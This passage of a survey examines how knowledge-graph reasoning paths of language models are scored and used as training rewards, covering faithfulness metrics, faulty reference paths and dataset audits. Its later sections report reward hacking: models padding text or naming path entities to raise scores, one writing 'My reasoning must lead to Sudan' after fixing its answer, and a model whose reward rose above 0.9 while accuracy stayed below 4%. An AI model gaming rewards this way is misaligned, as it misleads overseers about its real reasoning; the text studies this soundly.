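Nobody checked the program on GrailQA, where its results are hardest to believe. ChatGPT answered 21.55% of the questions correctly but had faithful chains for only 3.8%. Nguyen and colleagues note that GrailQA is the more complex dataset, and the models may well have reasoned badly on it, but the program may also have failed to match their sentences to the right triples. For matching failures alone to explain the difference, the program would have had to miss about 82% of the faithful chains, compared with 16% in the human check. That seems unlikely, but a smaller rise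 in its error rate could still have lowered the scores a lot. The edit distances can't show how much each problem contributed, because they use the same matched triples.

Answers are also judged more leniently than steps. An answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer or is contained in one, while the whole chain counts as unfaithful if a single step scores below the threshold.

### Later ways of scoring written steps

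Having the model write triples directly can reduce translation errors. *VeriLLMed* (2026), a tool for finding errors in medical models, prompts the model for a diagnosis and a path of medical entities and relations. It first tries to match each entity exactly to a name in the graph. If that fails, it uses embedding similarity, with a high threshold because many medical concepts have similar meanings. Writing the path as triples makes it easier to read, but doesn't show that the path led to the diagnosis.

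Other recent metrics score the overlap between the model's path and the graph's, or combine grounding with accuracy. *SPARK* (2026) computes an F1 score between the two paths, so a partly correct path gets partial credit. It interprets high accuracy with a low Path F1 as a sign that the model bypassed the intended reasoning, but a failed match or a different valid route would also produce this pattern.

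*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies a graph-grounding score by answer F1. Whether this works better than subtracting depends on whether the scores are multiplied before or after averaging. If half the answers are correct and half the chains are grounded, the product of the averages is 0.25, whether the grounded chains belong to the correct answers or the wrong ones. Multiplying the scores for each question before averaging, as HotpotQA's joint score does, would distinguish these cases.

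Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought by default, create a further difficulty because they often check their work or try a route and abandon it. Under Nguyen and colleagues' coherence rule, a single detour could get an otherwise good chain classed as unfaithful. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) puts extra steps in separate categories. Human annotators compared 1,080 responses with reference paths, counting each document that a model used as one hop. The responses came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

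On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models made exactly the right hops in around 80% of responses. On the harder MuSiQue dataset, the larger models did so in 45 to 65%. DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gap there between answer accuracy, which was very high, and hop accuracy, which was much lower. The most common fault across the datasets was taking too many hops. On four-hop questions, 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses included irrelevant hops before the required ones were complete. Some of those hops may have been harmless exploration, so the reasoning in these responses was not necessarily unsound.

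Yadav and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini do the annotation task, first listing the hops and then choosing a category. It agreed with the human labels 46.6% to 92.6% of the time, depending on the model being evaluated and the dataset. Averaged over the six models, agreement was 85% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 70% on HotpotQA and 65% on MuSiQue, though for three of the models agreement was lowest on HotpotQA.

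Checking steps against text or web pages avoids the limits of a small graph. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) used a language model with web search to verify the facts in reasoning traces. On a set of factual questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Question difficulty could contribute to this gap, because harder questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a difference remained when the study compared traces for the same question.

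*GRACE* (2026), which checks steps against supplied text, found that 49.5% of traces with an unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. This figure is not directly comparable to the 26% calculated for ChatGPT, which is the share of correct answers whose chains failed.

A model's written reasoning still needs checking when the model is given a graph path. In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B graph paths for ComplexWebQuestions, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 51% to 67%. The paths ended at the correct answer, so a model could have copied it. Zhang and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't show how closely the reasoning followed the paths.

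*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) can show which hops give a model trouble without reading its chain of thought or matching sentences to triples. It splits four-hop questions into separate sub-questions. In one example, the model has to identify the author of the play *Candida*, find his country, do a calculation, and use the result to pick an Irish political party. GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning answered 70.8% of the full multiple-choice questions correctly. When the sub-questions included the correct answers to earlier ones, it got 93 to 96% right on the first three hops and 79.6% on the last. But a model that can answer every sub-question may still skip those steps when it answers the full question.

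## When the reference path is wrong or not the only one

A reference path can mislead an evaluator in two ways. If it is only one of several sound paths, a model that takes another path will appear to have used a shortcut. If the reference path is faulty, a model can get a perfect score for steps that don't support the answer.

Suppose Ada has a brother, Eli, and the graph contains two routes to him:

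- (Ada, father, Ben), (Ben, son, Eli)
- (Ada, mother, Dora), (Dora, son, Eli)

Both routes answer "Who is Ada's brother?" equally well. If the reference path goes through Ben, a walk through Dora has a path edit distance of 2, an edge F1 of 0 and a relation F1 of 0.5. The walk "mother, place of birth", which reached Leeds by coincidence, had the same two F1 scores. Best-match scoring, as in THESEUS, wouldn't help, because it accepts only paths that follow the annotated relation chain.

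HiddenPathQA's question about irbesartan has the opposite problem. Its reference path through a gene doesn't establish that the drug works, but a system that retrieves exactly that path gets a Path F1 of 1.

### Human ratings for every route

Rating all the routes a system might take can avoid dependence on a single reference. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) did this for link prediction, in which a model fills in the missing tail of a triple and gives a path as its explanation. One model correctly predicted that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but its path went through Los Angeles. Many people die there, mostly of natural causes, so the path reaches the right answer without explaining it.

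Lv and colleagues built their ratings in four steps:

1. A search program listed every path of up to three relations between the two ends of each test triple, about 16 million in all.
2. They dropped the entities, which left 96,019 rules. Each rule pairs a relation chain with the relation it is supposed to predict.
3. For the 15,458 rules that predicted correctly at least 1% of the time, people rated up to ten real paths each as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). A rule's score is the average over its paths.
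4. All other rules got a fixed score of 0.005 or 0.069, based on samples of 500.

One rule predicts that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse. This is correct for *Victor/Victoria*, which Blake Edwards produced and which starred his wife, Julie Andrews, but the raters gave the rule a score of 0.

The evaluation then uses three measures:

- Path recall = the share of test triples for which the model finds any path to the correct answer.
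- Local interpretability = the average rating of the model's top-ranked path to the correct answer, where it finds one.
- Global interpretability = path recall × local interpretability.

Path recall matters because a model that finds paths for only a few triples can still have a high average rating. NeuralLP, which learns rules, had an average rating (local interpretability) of 80.4 out of 100, but it found paths for only 10.2% of the triples, so its global score was 8.2. MINERVA had an average rating of only 28.1 but found paths for 70.7% of the triples, for a global score of 19.8. The best path-finding agent had a global score of 30.6.

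A program that always picked the highest-rated path available would score 63.4. So the agents often missed better paths, but for many true facts the graph contained no fully reasonable path of three relations or fewer. A reference path sampled between two entities may therefore connect them without explaining anything.

Rating rules instead of individual paths saves a lot of work but loses detail. To check the method, Lv and colleagues had people rate 300 sampled paths from each model directly. The two sets of global scores differed by only 1.8 points on average, but MINERVA rose from 19.8 to 25.3, moving it from below all three versions of MultiHopKG to above two of them. Individual ratings are also noisy: the path "Sheryl Crow is a guitarist, and guitarists use guitars" got 1, while the same path for Carly Simon got 0.5. The ratings apply to one graph with 182 relations, so a new graph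 needs new ones.

### Path spuriousness

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, replaced human ratings with a count. Their idea is that a coincidental path usually stops working when other entities take the place of those along it. A program starts at the same topic entity and follows the same relation chain in every way the graph allows. Then:

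Path spuriousness = 1 − (walks that end at a correct answer / all walks that follow the chain)

In their example, Tom studied at MIT, and three routes lead from him to it:

| Route from Tom to MIT | Walks that follow the chain | Walks that end at a school Tom attended | Path spuriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of his teachers works there | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One of his friends studied there | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
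| Someone born in his country visited it | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |

This measure works well for Ada's brother. If Eli is the only son of both Ben and Dora, both routes to him have a spuriousness of 0, so neither counts as a shortcut. But the coincidental route to Leeds also scores 0, because Ada has one mother with one birthplace, so only one walk follows the chain, and it ends at the right town. Following the same chain from many people would show that the match is a coincidence, because a mother's birthplace seldom matches the paternal grandfather's.

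Jiang and colleagues turned the measure into a training reward. The ordinary part of the reward, the answer reward, is 1 for a correct answer. For any other answer, it is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the answer is true, since graphs leave out many true facts. A path's reasonableness is the average of this reward over the ends of all walks that follow its chain. They tried two ways of combining them:

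- Minimum reward = min(answer reward, reasonableness)
- Weighted reward = α × reasonableness + (1 − α) × answer reward, where α shrinks during training

If the probability model gave 0 to every wrong school, the minimum reward for the route through Tom's compatriot would be 0.33, while a reward based only on the answer would be 1.

The table compares agents trained with these rewards to MultiHopKG trained with its original partial rewards for plausible answers. "Sound" is 100 minus the average path spuriousness, in per cent, of the path to the correct answer. The Kinship dataset has 104 people and is separate from Hinton's two families.

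| Dataset | MultiHopKG: Hits@1 | MultiHopKG: sound | Minimum reward: Hits@1 | Minimum reward: sound | Weighted reward: Hits@1 | Weighted reward: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 90.5 | 65.3 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 71.3 |
| Kinship | 78.8 | 48.4 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 53.7 |
| FB15K-237 | 32.7 | 50.6 | 30.9 | 64.1 | 32.5 | 58.4 |
| WN18RR | 41.2 | 73.9 | 42.1 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 81.4 |
| NELL-995 | 65.0 | 79.1 | 65.7 | 81.5 | 63.8 | 78.1 |

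On Kinship, the minimum reward raised the soundness score by 26 points and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. It made little difference on NELL-995, where entities have fewer than two edges on average. Jiang and colleagues suggest that most paths there have few alternative walks to count. The measure fails on Ada's mother for the same reason.

The training curves are good evidence that rewarding correct answers can teach an agent unsound reasoning paths. Early in training, MultiHopKG's accuracy rose while its soundness score fell, most clearly on UMLS and Kinship.

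The gains in the table are weaker evidence that the new agents reason better, because training rewarded nearly the same quantity that the table reports. To check the measure, Jiang and colleagues scored AMIE+, a program that finds logical rules in a graph. It had the best soundness score on all five datasets, but AMIE+ favours rules that often predict correctly, so this test is partly circular too. In direct human ratings on Lv and colleagues' graph, AMIE+ scored almost the same as MINERVA (global scores of 26.5 and 25.3).

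### Crediting any route, or asking a language model

Moore, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *DotRAG*, wanted to evaluate retrieval on datasets that supply answers and hop counts but no reference paths. They credit intermediate entities on any path of the right length between the topic entity and an answer:

Golden proximity = intermediate entities retrieved / all intermediate entities on such paths

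When the question asks for Ada's brother, both of her parents, Ben and Dora, count towards the score. This avoids favouring one parent, but a system that retrieves only the route through Ben gets 0.5, even though that route is enough to find the answer. The score also ignores relations, so entities on a coincidental path count as much as those on a sound one, and it does not penalise retrieving irrelevant entities.

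These weaknesses affected the results for two-hop questions on MetaQA, the film dataset. BM25, a keyword search, scored 99.44% on golden proximity but retrieved only 17.01% of the correct answers. DotRAG, in which a language model guides the search, scored 96.41% and retrieved 97.78%. When Moore and colleagues replaced the language model's decisions with random ones, golden proximity was still 90.35%, while answer retrieval fell to 47.81%. On a two-hop path, the only intermediate entity is a neighbour of the entity named in the question. A keyword search for that name can therefore find nearly all the intermediate entities without reaching the answers.

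A language model can judge a path without a list of accepted paths. In *GraphWalker*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check the training questions for a graph agent. A program generated paths by walking through the graph at random, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a question for each path. GPT-4o-mini then graded the completeness of the path, its relevance to the question and the coherence of the question. The researchers discarded questions with an average score below 9 out of 10.

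Without the filter, an agent trained on example trajectories alone answered 46.2% of ComplexWebQuestions correctly instead of 68.3%. So the grades were useful for selecting training data, but this doesn't show that the surviving paths were sound. A question graded 10, 10 and 7 averages 9 and passes, even if the 7 is for an incomplete path. Xu and colleagues didn't use the grader on the agent's own paths at test time. An evaluator who did so would need to check its grades against human ratings, because a grader that already has the answer may pass a weak path that reaches it.

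### What audits of the datasets found

In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked over 1,000 question–answer pairs from 16 datasets. They report that 57% were correct on average, although the figures in their table average about 56%. The table below gives five of their results. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the sample size.

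| Dataset | Pairs checked | Judged correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% | 42–62% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.3% | 44–55% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% | 20–43% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% | 12–32% |
| FreebaseQA | 60 | 98.7% | – |

Two of these figures are uncertain for other reasons. The paper's text gives 25% for MetaQA, and 98.7% does not match any whole number of correct pairs out of 60. The intervals still leave little doubt that errors are common in ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA, the two datasets on which Nguyen and colleagues compared answers with written reasoning.

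Zhang and colleagues judged questions and answers, not reference paths, so these aren't error rates for paths. How much a wrong answer affects a path score depends on the kind of mistake:

- WebQSP gives 2005 as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Any path that ends at a year is a faulty reference for that question.
- It gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. The path from the country to its president may still be right, even though the fact at the end is out of date.
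- Dynamic-KGQA asks for an American actress known for her work in a film in which she also starred, and accepts only Lindsay Lohan. A system that finds Barbra Streisand by the same kind of path gets no credit for its answer.

The wording of other questions calls for a different kind of answer from the accepted one. A ComplexWebQuestions example in Xu and colleagues' case study asks "Where is the home stadium" of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The accepted answer is Busch Stadium, but a reader could reasonably answer "St. Louis".

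Besides the incomplete questions that Zhong and colleagues found in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, MQuAKE has reference answers that can become wrong when researchers test its cases together. Each case changes one or more facts, and researchers often apply all the changes from a sample of 3,000 cases at once. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in 998 of the 3,000 cases (33%), changes from other cases made the reference answer wrong. For example, one case might give Britain a new prime minister, while the reference answer to another case's question about the prime minister's spouse is still the previous prime minister's spouse.

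A strict path score makes this worse, because a model that correctly applies a change from another case would fail under the exact-match rule in *PokeMQA*. For this reason, the experiments in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) use MQuAKE-2002, the set that remains after removing the 998 conflicting cases. The conflicts come from combining changes, so they shouldn't affect tests that use the original facts.

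A benchmark with correct reference answers may still not be a useful test. Zhang and colleagues found fewer errors in FreebaseQA than in any other dataset they audited, but GPT-4o answered 90.39% of its questions without a graph, and they judged many of the questions too simple to test reasoning.

### Questions that one edge already answers

An edge (Ada, brother, Eli) would be a shortcut past both parents. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, built a benchmark called BRINK by deleting such edges. A program first finds rules in the graph, such as "a parent's child is a sibling". For each rule, it picks cases where the graph contains both the conclusion and the facts it follows from, and deletes only the conclusion. GPT-4 then writes a question about the deleted edge. This is better than deleting edges at random, which can make a question unanswerable.

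Many questions have several correct answers, and the program may have deleted the direct edge to only one of them, which Zhou and colleagues call the hard answer. They therefore report two scores and their ratio:

- Hits@Any = the share of questions for which the system gives at least one correct answer.
- Hits@Hard = the share for which its answers include the hard one.
- Hard Hits Rate = Hits@Hard / Hits@Any.

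On questions about family relationships, a system called Generate-on-Graph had a Hits@Any of 0.60 with the complete graph and 0.58 after the deletions, but its Hard Hits Rate fell from 0.96 to 0.28. Multiplying the two scores shows that it found the hard answer to about 58% of the questions before the deletions and 16% after. It had mostly kept its Hits@Any score by finding other answers that still had a direct edge. The Hard Hits Rate also fell noticeably for the six systems in the main experiment.

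Deleting the direct edge prevents a system from just looking up the hard answer, but the remaining path may still be unsound because BRINK accepts rules that are right as little as 30% of the time in the graph. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, two men are inferred to be brothers because one is a child's father and the other is the child's uncle, but the uncle could be the mother's brother. In another, the currency of *Annie Hall*'s budget is inferred from the film's country, a place in that country and the currency of that place's economic statistics.

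Zhou and colleagues checked whether the questions were still answerable by giving GPT-4o the supporting paths and the rules. It found the deleted answer in 90 to 94% of cases, depending on the graph. This shows that a model can apply a rule it is given, but a model that refused to conclude that an uncle must be the father's brother would be marked wrong.

### Evidence that lies on no path

Sometimes no single path contains all the evidence. One question in Xu and colleagues' test set is which film about the Korean War Ring Lardner Jr. wrote. The answer, *MASH*, is where two paths meet, one from the war and one from the writer. Either path alone could lead to other films, so the reference has to include both.

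Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, describe a harder case, in which some of the evidence isn't on any path between the two entities. Their benchmark, NoRA, consists of small sets of facts and general rules about family and everyday life. In one example, the task is to work out where Mary lives from three facts:

- John is Mary's child.
- John lives in Rome.
- John goes to school with Eve.

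In NoRA, anyone with a schoolmate is underage, and underage children live with their parents. Suppose Mary is John's mother, John lives in Rome, and Eve is John's schoolmate. It follows that Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome has two edges and goes through John. The conclusion also depends on the edge from John to Eve, which isn't on that path, because without it John might be an adult who lives far from his mother.

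In this example, a path metric gives the better retrieval a lower score. If the reference is the two-edge path, a system that retrieves only those two edges has an edge F1 of 1, although they don't justify assuming that John lives with Mary. A system that retrieves all three edges has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an edge F1 of 0.8. Accepting more paths as references wouldn't help, because no path from Mary to Rome includes Eve. Golden proximity and path spuriousness have the same limitation, because both consider only paths between the topic entity and an answer.

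Das and colleagues define a proof's off-path edge count as the number of its edges that lie on no path between the two entities. The count is 1 in the Mary example. They trained several graph models on problems with a count of up to 2 and tested them on problems with a count of 3 or more. One version of the Edge Transformer, the strongest type of model in the study, solved 90.0% of new problems similar to its training data but only 3.7% of those with 3 or more off-path edges. No model solved more than 11% of the problems in that harder group.

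They also gave all the rules to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. It almost always answered correctly when there were no off-path edges. With three off-path edges, it solved none of the problems that needed seven inference steps. Newer models may do much better, but a path metric would still score their evidence incorrectly.

The solution is to make the reference a set of edges that together prove the answer, whether or not they form a path. The evidence triples in Ho and colleagues' dataset already have a suitable format. Edge F1 works on such a set without changes, but path edit distance doesn't, because a proof with a side branch has no single order.

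### Matching the remedy to the error

Accepting several reference paths keeps an evaluator from treating a sound alternative as a shortcut, if the references can use different relation chains. For Ada's brother, adding the route through Dora is enough. But each new reference needs checking, because a program that accepted every path ending at the answer would give full marks to the coincidental route to Leeds.

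Human validation is the best protection against faulty reference paths, but checking only the annotated path won't reveal other good ones. Lv and colleagues addressed both problems by having every path rated, which meant rating 102,694 paths for a single graph.

Deleting direct edges stops a system from answering a question by looking up one fact, but it corrects neither error. Without the edge (Ada, brother, Eli), the routes through Ben and Dora are still equally good, so the evaluator still needs both. Deletion can even make the reference worse, as it would for irbesartan if the graph had an edge recording what the drug treats.

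It therefore makes sense to delete the direct edges, then list the remaining routes to the answer and have people rate them. This is most practical for benchmarks such as HiddenPathQA, which give each question its own small graph, because raters need to check only the relation chains that end at the correct answer.

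## Using path agreement as a training reward

A path score can also serve as a reward during training. Jiang and colleagues used path spuriousness this way for graph-walking agents. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) applies the idea to a language model's written reasoning, rewarding the model for naming the entities on the reference path.

The graph is the Unified Medical Language System, which links diseases, drugs, symptoms and other medical concepts. A language model turned paths through this graph into four-option questions, mostly about patients. The training set has 24,660 questions with paths of one to three hops. The test set, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions with paths of two to five hops, so some test paths are longer than any in training.

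Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions to 19,660 of the questions. In reinforcement learning, it writes two responses to each of the other 5,000 questions, a program scores both, and training makes the better-scoring response more likely.

### The coverage reward

The program breaks the reasoning text and the names of the path's entities into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then calculates:

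- Coverage = path-entity tokens found in the reasoning text / all path-entity tokens
- Path reward = repetition factor × min(1.2 × coverage + bonus, 1.5), where the bonus is 0.3 if at least two tokens match and 0 otherwise
- Answer reward = 0.1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one
- Total reward = path reward + answer reward

The repetition factor lowers the score of text that repeats itself. The table below applies the reward to the question about the birthplace of Ada's paternal grandfather. It assumes no repetition, so the factor is 1, and counts each of the four path entities (Ada, Ben, Carl and Leeds) as one token.

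| Reasoning text | Answer | Coverage | Path reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's father is Ben, Ben's father is Carl, and Carl was born in Leeds. | Leeds (correct) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Ada's brother is Carl, and Carl's son Ben was born in Leeds. | Leeds (correct) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Ada's family came from Leeds. | Leeds (correct) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| It was probably a northern town. | Leeds (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
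| Ada's father is Ben, Ben's father is Carl, and Carl left Leeds for York. | York (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The second text gets the family relationships wrong but receives the same reward as the first. Coverage measures only the recall of entities and does not account for relations or order. It also has no precision term, so naming extra entities does not lower the reward. The third text omits both Ben and Carl but still receives 1.0, because the topic entity and the answer count as path entities.

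Kansal and Jha write on the project page for *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* that a model whose reasoning mentions the right entities and relations has "demonstrably engaged" with the right steps. But the published formula doesn't include relations, and a model can mention an entity without using it in an inference.

Two of the safeguards are also weaker than they appear. The cap of 1.5 never lowers a score, because full coverage plus the bonus comes to exactly 1.5. The paper describes the bonus as requiring two distinct entities, but the formula counts tokens, so a two-word name such as "brain neoplasms" could earn the bonus by itself.

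The last two rows show that a wrong answer with full coverage (1.5 − 1 = 0.5) can score higher than a correct answer with no coverage (0.1). This should be rare, because the wrong response needs a path reward more than 1.1 higher than the correct one's. If both texts match at least two tokens, that requires a coverage gap of more than 92 percentage points.

More often, the two responses will both be right or both be wrong. The answer reward is then the same for both, so training favours the one with the higher path reward. The usual form of the training algorithm also divides each response's advantage by the spread of the scores. With only two responses, this cancels out the size of the gap between their scores, so naming one more token than the other response has the same effect as naming every token when the other names none.

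### How much the path reward added

Kansal and Jha compared rewards on Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Reward used after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 70.86% |
| Path reward only | 79.29% |
| Answer reward only (1 or 0) | 79.46% |
| Answer reward only (0.1 or −1) | 79.54% |
| Path reward and answer reward (1 or 0) | 68.03% |
| Path reward and answer reward (0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |
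| All rewards, including similarity and thinking quality | 55.21% |

The best combination beat fine-tuning alone by 11.3 points, but rewarding correct answers added 8.7 of those and the path reward only 2.7. The table gives one figure per reward, so some of the 2.7 points could come from variation between training runs. With the 1-or-0 answer reward, adding the path reward lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, which Kansal and Jha attribute to instability. When they skipped fine-tuning, adding the path reward gave results 1.8 to 3.3 points worse than the answer reward alone at all three training-set sizes.

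Kansal and Jha then trained the 14-billion-parameter version with the best combination. Its accuracy was 83.62%, compared with 75.95% for fine-tuning alone. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, where accuracy reached 89.33%, its highest at any length. They conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and the 8B results aren't broken down by hop count. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers might have improved accuracy on long questions just as much.

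The trained model was also most accurate on the longest paths, which is odd because five-hop questions should be harder if each hop can go wrong. By contrast, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro stagnated or fell as paths got longer. The trained model may have learned regularities in how the questions are written, because the training and test questions came from the same graph and the same process. It is less likely to have memorised paths. Only 1.0% of test questions share a chain of three triples with a training question, and accuracy on those was 78.4%, compared with 82.0% on questions that share none.

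Kansal and Jha also shuffled the wrong answer options, leaving the correct one in place. Accuracy fell only from 83.62% to 82.45%, but a model with a learned preference for certain letters could also pass this test. The model without reinforcement learning was about as stable (75.95% to 74.91%), so the path reward doesn't explain the stability.

### Did the model follow the path?

These results are all accuracy scores. They show that the trained models answer new questions better, but none measures the reasoning separately from the reward.

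One sample response suggests that the model doesn't always follow the reference path. The question describes a 17-year-old who is having chemotherapy for Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and whose doctor is considering treatments to build muscle. The correct answer is that some anabolic steroids can cause birth defects. The five-hop reference path goes through brain neoplasms (tumours) and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the model mentions neither and goes straight from steroids to birth defects. This is a better argument, since the patient doesn't have a brain tumour. However, the model also writes that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", a mistake that a reward for naming entities can't penalise.

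### Rewards that invite exploitation

Kansal and Jha also tried a reward for "thinking quality". 50% of it depended on whether the reasoning was longer than 20 characters, 30% on words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% on numbered lists. A text can satisfy all three without any medical content. They report that this reward often led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. The run that combined all the rewards scored 55.21%, below the original model's 64.98%. The path reward may also have contributed to this drop, because it had already performed badly with the 1-or-0 answer reward.

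Coverage has a similar weakness, since a longer text has more chances to name the right entities. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, describe this as a common failure, in which a model writes at greater length and mentions path entities incidentally. Their version of the reward has several safeguards:

- A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1.
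- Only responses with correct answers can earn the path reward, which can't exceed 0.8.
- Very long responses lose up to 1 point.

A wrong answer can therefore never earn a higher reward than a correct one. Because of the cap, coverage above 62.5% earns nothing extra. But the reward still ignores relations, so it wouldn't drop if the model named the right entities but gave the wrong relation between them. Stephen and Jha list this among the model's recurring errors, such as describing a modulatory link as inhibitory.

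Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on three- to five-hop questions from 87.3% to 89.5%. Stephen and Jha don't report a run with the answer reward alone, and they leave a systematic study of path agreement to future work. Their printed example shows why one is needed. They say the model identifies local interneurons and links them to the cerebellum, but the response mentions neither. It notes that the animals' fine movements are impaired, then mostly rules out the other options.

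### Rewarding whole triples

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, include relations in the reward. Their model receives a question and part of a graph, written out as triples, and produces reasoning followed by a list of answers. The rewards are:

- Path reward = reference triples whose head, relation and tail all appear in the reasoning text / all reference triples
- Total reward = answer F1 + α × path reward, where α sets the weight of the path reward

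If a dataset has no annotated paths, a program finds the paths from the topic entity to the answer, up to a maximum length. Gemini 2.5 Flash then discards paths that don't fit the question's meaning.

This reward is zero for "Ada's family came from Leeds". But the three parts of a triple can appear anywhere in the text, in any order, so "Carl's father is Ben, Ben's father is Ada, place of birth Leeds" gets the full path reward even though it reverses both family relationships. The correct text in the first row of the table above gets only 0.67 because it uses "was born in" instead of "place of birth".

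Yan and colleagues tested their training method with and without the path reward. Adding the reward raised answer F1 from 70.8 to 73.9 on ComplexWebQuestions and from 77.3 to 81.3 on WebQSP. This is better evidence that a path reward can improve answers than Kansal and Jha's comparison by hop count, which doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

On ComplexWebQuestions, the share of reference triples that the model mentioned in its reasoning rose from 0.689 to 0.723. This was expected, since that share is nearly the quantity being rewarded. The number of triples mentioned for each correct one also fell from 3.028 to 2.887, and responses became about a quarter shorter. Padding the text with extra triples would have increased both the ratio and the length, so the model probably didn't gain coverage that way.

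A reward based on graph edit distance worked less well. Its best F1 on ComplexWebQuestions was 69.7, slightly below the score from training with no path reward. Yan and colleagues suggest that this reward is too lenient, because a model can raise it by adding or replacing nodes and edges without matching the path precisely.

One example response reasons backwards from its answer. The question asks for the country that imports from Japan and has the ISO number 736, which isn't in the supplied graph. Partway through, the model writes that the correct answer is Sudan and that it needs to find a path there. Later it adds, "My reasoning must lead to Sudan." The model may have learned this from fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the worked solutions after receiving the correct answers. A reward that searches the text for matching names can't distinguish a path that led to the answer from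 one the model looked for afterwards.

### Stopping good steps from hiding a bad one

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a piece of reasoning. Adding or averaging the scores can let good later steps make up for an earlier mistake. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this problem risk compensation and address it in *SCPRM*.

Suppose one path has step scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.65 for all four steps. The first has the higher average (0.70 against 0.65) despite its one very bad step. Multiplying the scores reverses the order, with 0.07 for the first path and 0.18 for the second. SCPRM uses the logarithm of such a product:

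- Past reward = log(1 − p₁) + log(1 − p₂) + … + log(1 − pₖ), where pₜ is the estimated probability that step t is risky or wrong
- Future reward = log w, where w estimates how well the path so far fits the question
- Total reward = past reward + future reward

Every term in the past reward is zero or negative, so a later step cannot cancel an earlier penalty. But this also favours short paths. The scores of two steps that each score 0.9 multiply to 0.81, and those of four multiply to 0.66. The future reward is meant to correct this. If a question requires a path from a disease to a gene to a microRNA, a path that stops at the gene should get a low w.

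Chen and colleagues don't use SCPRM to train the model that answers. It guides a search through the graph, and the entity at the end of the best-scoring path becomes the answer. They first tested whether it could pick the better of two paths, using Llama 3.1 8B as the base model:

| Scoring method | Medical | Legal | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 91.8% | 86.7% | 80.2% |
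| SCPRM | 95.3% | 88.1% | 81.9% |
| SCPRM without the future reward | 89.7% | 80.3% | 71.3% |

SCPRM did best, though its lead on the legal and ComplexWebQuestions data is about the size of the variation between runs. The results don't show that preventing good steps from compensating for bad ones caused the improvement. Without the future reward, SCPRM did worse than the ordinary model on all three datasets, and an earlier method that also multiplies step probabilities did worse than the ordinary model in eight of nine comparisons. Checking whether a path fits the question seems to matter at least as much as preventing compensation.

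### Why evaluation needs a different measure

Coverage can be useful evidence about reasoning before a model is trained on it, because a model that works through Ben and Carl will usually name them. Training on coverage weakens that connection, because it rewards any text that raises the score, including text that names Ben and Carl without using them. Testing on new questions doesn't solve this, because the model can do the same thing there.

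In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show how far a score can diverge from what it is supposed to measure. They trained a small model on competition mathematics using only the scores of process reward models. Its rewards rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style.

One of their reward models scored each solution by its lowest step score, so good steps couldn't compensate for a bad one. The model trained on it still exploited the reward, learning to avoid errors by writing very little and leaving out substance. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that a search can also exploit a faulty score, because it may keep extending a path whose wrong steps look plausible. That risk applies to SCPRM even though it doesn't train the answering model.

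A second measure can reveal when training starts to exploit the first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained medical models on grades from either a weak or a strong grader, then tested them on HealthBench, a benchmark not used in training. With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement. With the strong grader, the score was still rising when training ended.

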